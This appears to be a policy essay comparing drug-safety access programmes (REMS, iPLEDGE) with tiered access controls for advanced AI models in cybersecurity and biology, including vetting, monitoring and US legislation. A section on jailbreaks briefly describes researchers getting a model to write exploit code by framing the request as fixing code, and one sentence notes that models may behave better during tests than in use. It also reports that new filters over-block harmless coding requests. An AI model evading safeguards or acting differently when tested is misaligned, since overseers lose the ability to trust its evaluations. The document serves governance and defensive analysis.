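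Anthropic now gives access to Mythos by application instead of invitation. Security teams apply through its Cyber Verification Program and life scientists through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The cyber program is for teams doing legitimate security work on systems they are authorised to protect. It has had three access tiers since October and excludes free accounts, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company worked with the US government to set up access for life scientists because the public Fable models block professional questions in biology and drug development.

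By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data may keep those agreements for now. Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring of records that stay on customers' own systems. Access also depends on the US government, whose export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time.

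Many more people can use Mythos indirectly, without prompting it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have the model scan their code. They receive a list of vulnerabilities and suggested patches, and a person must approve each patch. Because customers cannot prompt the model, they cannot ask it to write an attack. Spravato's REMS similarly keeps the spray inside certified clinics.

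Axios points out that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Bristol Myers Squibb has similar power over which pharmacies can dispense its myeloma drugs, though Congress has banned manufacturers from using a REMS against generic competitors.

### Stricter checks for riskier biology tools

Many biological AI tools come from academic labs with no staff to vet users. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) give such developers a scheme for managing access. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The scheme has four risk levels. At every level above the first, the checks are lighter if the developer hosts the tool instead of letting users download it.

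| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Learns from the sequences of many organisms, with no laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of a gene therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified, legitimate users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
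| 4. High | Learns from genomes of dangerous pathogens, validated with new experiments | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project | Identified, legitimate users with a reason |

The developer identifies a legitimate user by checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation. A user who must have a reason for access also has to show identification or join a call, and show that they belong to the scientific community. If access is for a specific project, the developer checks funding documents or institutional oversight, or contacts one of the user's colleagues who knows the plans.

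Hosting a model justifies lighter checks because the developer can see how people use it, notice unusual numbers of queries and keep safeguards in place. Someone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. Hosting can also help honest users because they need less technical skill and no powerful computer of their own.

Carter and Butchello also want developers to check whether users at the stricter levels have completed training on preventing misuse, "if available". This comes closest to the training that a REMS can require of prescribers, although the caveat suggests there may be no such course yet. Companies that sell synthetic DNA are stricter about dangerous orders, and often want signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

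Small labs may struggle to pay for any of this, and tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-known institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, adds that promotion committees have only recently begun to reward open code and downloadable models, and that most would give a researcher little credit for a restricted release.

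### Checking each answer

The company programmes approve a user and then relax a model's safeguards for a whole field of work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed checking the user's credentials against each answer. A vaccine researcher might need to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might an attacker who has split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. The request alone doesn't show which of them is asking, because the attacker can invent a good reason.

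Under Wybitul's proposal, a classifier sorts each answer into a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system releases the answer only if the user has the credential that category requires. Otherwise it refuses and explains which credential is missing. In borderline cases it releases the answer but logs it for review. Most answers need no credential, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests from anyone. For the first version, Wybitul suggested a single high-risk category covering advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. An outside company would confirm with the user's institution that they work there.

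The classifier could be a separate filter like those that developers already use. Wybitul also suggested building it into the model by training a small module on virology alone. Whenever the model used that module, the system would check for a virology credential. The idea still needs testing in large models.

Any such scheme needs agreed categories. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 expert-written biology test questions into three. Models should refuse to answer 249 of them for general users because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern research with both good and bad uses, which verified scientists should be able to discuss with models. The remaining 144 are safe and should always be answered.

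Wybitul's proposal has the same timing as iPLEDGE's authorisations, but a virologist's affiliation doesn't show what they intend to do with the next answer, whereas a pregnancy test does show the patient's condition that month.

### Restricting the data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes putting the control earlier, on the training data for biological models. When developers left viral data out of the training of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

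One proposal would sort biological data into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs). BDL-0 would cover the vast majority of biological data and have no restrictions. BDL-1 data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect animals, would require managed access with logs of who used it. At BDL-2 users would have to prove their identity and use hardware keys, and at BDL-3 they would need approval for the particular use. BDL-4 would cover data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, and it would require screening in advance. At the top two levels researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that had passed a check. Some secure environments already used in health research also require training and a signed agreement.

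Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal is the AI proposal most like a REMS in who makes the decisions. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would bind private companies as well as researchers with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. The proposal includes these protections because committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and their refusals are hard to challenge.

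The rules would apply only to new data. They also assume that a model needs experimental data on how viruses behave before it can help design a dangerous virus. Some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and if that approach works well enough, the levels will need revision.

### Each element and its nearest counterpart

Writers on AI policy often discuss the FDA's premarket approval, but nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of REMS with restricted access to AI. The table pairs each kind of ETASU with the AI control closest to it in function.

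| Element of a REMS | Nearest AI counterpart | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber training, experience or certification | Vetting of users and their organisations; a course on preventing misuse | Vetting in use; course proposed by Carter and Butchello |
| Certified pharmacies | Approved partners that build a model into their products; KYC checks by cloud companies | Partners in use; a legal duty on cloud companies proposed by Egan and Heim |
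| Dispensing only in certain settings | Approved accounts and projects; secure environments for data | Accounts and projects in use; environments for pathogen data proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues |
| Evidence of safe conditions before dispensing | Proof that a particular task is authorised, before the model helps | Missing; credential checks for each answer proposed by Wybitul |
| Monitoring of each patient | Monitoring of requests and answers | In use, but it looks for misuse, not for harm to the user |
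| Patient registry | A shared record of approved users and any harm that follows | Missing; companies keep their own records |

The fourth row matters most. A security tester who breaks into a client's network commits a crime unless the client has agreed to it. OpenAI requires Daybreak users to have permission, but it lists no step where they prove it for each job. A control that matched iPLEDGE would require the client to confirm which systems the tester may attack and until when, and the model would refuse to help outside those limits. The fentanyl REMS had a similar gap because it checked enrolment but not opioid tolerance.

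None of the company programmes described here lists a knowledge test either. This omission may matter less, given how iPLEDGE's monthly quiz worked in practice.

AI companies have one advantage over iPLEDGE, which cannot track what patients do after they leave the pharmacy. A company that hosts its own model can screen requests as they arrive and cut off a user halfway through a task. This could make up for some of the missing checks at the start, but only if the company can distinguish an authorised attack from a criminal one, and the text of the requests can look identical.

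## How far do the differences between drugs and AI models undermine the comparison?

A REMS is part of a system of drug regulation that took most of a century to build. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, set out the conditions that system depends on and asked how many of them hold for the most advanced AI models. They were writing about premarket approval. A REMS controls what happens after approval, so it needs only some of the same conditions.

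The FDA regulates an identifiable product, the molecule, and can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. A REMS also needs an identifiable product. An AI model is harder to identify because developers and customers can change its behaviour by training it further or building it into other software, and nobody has settled when the result counts as a new product. Company access programmes partly avoid this problem by attaching their rules to accounts and safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos.

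The FDA also knows which firms make drugs. Trials are expensive, companies want patents, and insurers pay only for listed products, so it is hard to sell a medicine in secret. A REMS also depends on knowing which pharmacies and prescribers handle the drug. The developers of the leading AI models are mostly well known, and cloud companies could notice an unreported training run. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training could bring in many small labs with little capacity to report what they do.

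Drug regulators can usually measure the risks they worry about. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, for example, and can estimate how likely it is. But a REMS can work without a precise estimate, because it needs only a specific serious risk and a condition on the drug's use that reduces it. Requiring a pregnancy test before isotretinoin makes sense even if nobody knows exactly what share of exposed fetuses the drug would harm.

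A REMS depends on a licensed profession even more than approval does. Doctors and pharmacists can lose their licences, and patients can sue them, which gives others some reason to trust what they say about a patient. Security testers and computational biologists need no licence to work, and if one company removes them from its access programme, they can apply to another. Employers and universities can vouch for people, as OpenAI and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework expect, but they have less to lose from a false statement than a doctor does.

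Carpenter and Ezell do not consider these obstacles permanent. From 1906 the US government could inspect medicines on sale and remove them, but it could not veto new drugs until the 1930s or demand proof that they worked until 1962.

### Copies and open weights

Isotretinoin has to be manufactured, and patients need more each month, so iPLEDGE can always withhold the next supply. Someone who has copied an AI model can keep using it without a new supply. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drugs that fail in development sit on a shelf, where they pose little danger, whereas thieves can steal an unreleased model and run it. Controls on AI users therefore depend on the developer's computer security in a way that a REMS does not.

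The comparison fails for open-weight models. A regulator might approve a hosted model partly because of its safeguards, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that anyone who downloads a model can remove them. They expect the standard for approving an open release could be prohibitively high, since such a release can't be reversed. No element of a REMS helps after an open release, because users already have the model and don't depend on a supplier who, like a pharmacy, could refuse to provide more.

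Restricting a hosted model can still give defenders time to prepare before someone releases an equally capable open model. Mozilla and other companies that maintain important software used private access to Mythos to find and patch vulnerabilities, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks might have been enough. Biological defences take much longer because governments have to develop vaccines and stockpile equipment. The same delay would achieve far less against a model that helps people make pathogens.

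Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Drug regulation gives some reason for optimism. European regulators once demanded less evidence than the FDA, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it. That took decades, however, and an AI model file spreads across borders more easily than a drug approved under lax rules abroad.

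### Jailbreaks and general-purpose models

A patient can get around iPLEDGE by falsifying a home pregnancy test, but each false test puts one pregnancy at risk. Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it for everyone to use. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company tries to ensure that jailbreaks either unlock very little or take a lot of effort to find, and it monitors use to catch those that succeed.

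Hosted models have an advantage because the developer can repair them for every user at once. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that within about two weeks the company had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. By contrast, the FDA and the makers of isotretinoin took more than two years to agree on new rules for iPLEDGE.

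The new filter added in the repair also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A REMS usually deals with one serious risk of a product that has a few medical uses. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, so restricting the whole model to prevent hacking would mostly have affected people who had nothing to do with it. Anthropic instead restricts particular capabilities.

The line around a capability is hard to draw, though. Anthropic says the reported jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. To be surer of catching dangerous requests, the company blocks many that are probably harmless. iPLEDGE enforces a much clearer line, which is whether a patient is pregnant.

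### Harms that nobody has seen yet

The FDA knew that isotretinoin was dangerous in pregnancy when it approved the drug, but restrictions on AI are often meant to prevent events that have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish risks that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to from risks that nobody has thought of. Testers mostly look for the first kind. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. AI models may also behave better during a test than they do in use.

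The FDA does not need certainty to require a REMS either, since it can consider potential harms as well as known ones. Some have also proposed using REMS to restrict the use of drugs approved on limited evidence until better evidence arrives. Staged release of an AI model follows the same logic. Both approaches depend on someone collecting that evidence, which may not happen. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments (31%) to study those drugs further.

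A successful restriction on an AI model might produce no evidence that it worked. The FDA can at least see whether the number of pregnancies reported to iPLEDGE changes. The goal of a programme to prevent an engineered pandemic would be zero events, but there would also be zero events if nobody had tried to cause one.

### Intent and scale

Most isotretinoin patients want to avoid the harm that iPLEDGE is meant to prevent, whereas AI companies are trying to detect people who want to cause harm and will lie to get access.

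Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a powerful biology model, 10 of them are malicious, and vetting rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the rest. Vetting would stop 8 malicious people and admit 2, but it would also refuse about 5,000 legitimate users, or roughly 625 for every malicious person it stops. Some of those legitimate users may be working on vaccines, so refusing them could reduce safety as well as convenience.

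If access restrictions stop 8 of 10 malicious users, and each would have harmed one person, the restrictions are a success because the number of victims falls from 10 to 2. Drug regulators accept results like that, as the FDA did with iPLEDGE.

Now suppose that any one of the 10 could start an epidemic that harms thousands. If each has an independent 20% chance of admission, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Vetting would have to reject 99% of malicious applicants to reduce that chance to about 10%. Lawmakers are concerned about harms on this scale. The original FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI from July 2026, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

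This calculation is too pessimistic if it assumes that everyone who gets in will succeed. An attacker would still need skill, materials and time, and the company can monitor what they do. If monitoring stopped 80% of the malicious users whom vetting had missed, each of the 10 would have a 4% chance of getting past both controls, and the chance that at least one did would be about 34%. Two mediocre controls can work much better than one, but only if the same trick does not defeat both. Someone using a respected virologist's stolen identity, for example, might pass the vetting and also look normal to the monitors.

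### Who can refuse access?

Manufacturers accept a REMS because the FDA can forbid them to sell the drug. No US agency clearly has that power over AI models. In June 2026 the government tried two substitutes for it within ten days.

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The government would help choose those partners, who would use the model to protect critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could leave gaps if major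 developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks.

The second was compulsory. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

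A registry of verified users, like the one iPLEDGE keeps, might have let Anthropic cut off only the people the order covered, but it would not have fixed how the government reached its decision. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly taken his researchers' findings to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. When it tested the findings, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Amazon is also a competitor. Drug manufacturers have used REMS to keep out generic rivals, so regulators have good reason to check safety claims from companies that might profit from a restriction.

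The order's legal basis is also doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but according to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the country when a foreign user prompts a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. One law the government might invoke excludes "informational materials". Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

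### The case for and against compulsory vetting

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI. It expects companies to capture the regulator and politicians to use it to punish companies they dislike. It considers retaliation a particular danger because people use AI to create expressive content. Free speech does distinguish AI from drugs, since a model's answers are more plausibly speech than a drug is, and US courts are very wary of rules that require official permission before publication. This objection seems stronger against a ban on publishing model weights than against a rule about who may use a hosted model to attack computer networks.

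Cato also thinks the government's conduct in June was in some ways worse than formal licensing. The FDA has an established process and has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, whereas AI companies had no public standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

In *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory vetting of AI models. Companies can leave a voluntary scheme whenever they like, and Sexton argues that nobody would tolerate this for medicines or nuclear energy. Under the proposal, trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first, and any decision to block or release one would be temporary and as reversible as possible. These features resemble a REMS more than a single decision to approve or refuse.

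Either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, or licensed private auditors could do the vetting. Sexton admits both options have problems. Agencies like the FDA can take years to act, while developers release new models every few months, and a White House could abuse a government veto. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees might approve any model they review.

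Rasser wants a 30-day review before release, mostly during the tests companies already run, and a 72-hour review for emergencies. The proposal resembles a REMS because it has several steps between approving a model and withdrawing it. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and monitoring, while a moderate increase in the risk of misuse could lead to more detailed logs and access for fewer users. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the government could restrict access until the developer fixed them. An acute threat to national security would trigger an emergency order.

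Under Rasser's plan, a restriction would lapse if the government missed its deadline for justifying it. By contrast, an existing REMS stays in force if the FDA is late. Rasser's rule protects users from official delay, but it could release a dangerous capability because an understaffed agency had not finished its work.

Cato, Sexton, Rasser and Anthropic disagree about how much power the government should have over AI models, but all of them want Congress to define that power.

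### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, but a Senate draft reported in September would (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

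Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on 3 December, comes closest to premarket approval. A developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would evaluate the model.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. A REMS has no equivalent of testing before internal use. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy.

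Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan wrote the original with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined the new version. The original went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

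As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three main bills mostly concern what a developer must do before it releases a model. They deal less with which users may access a dangerous capability and on what conditions, which is what a REMS controls. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.
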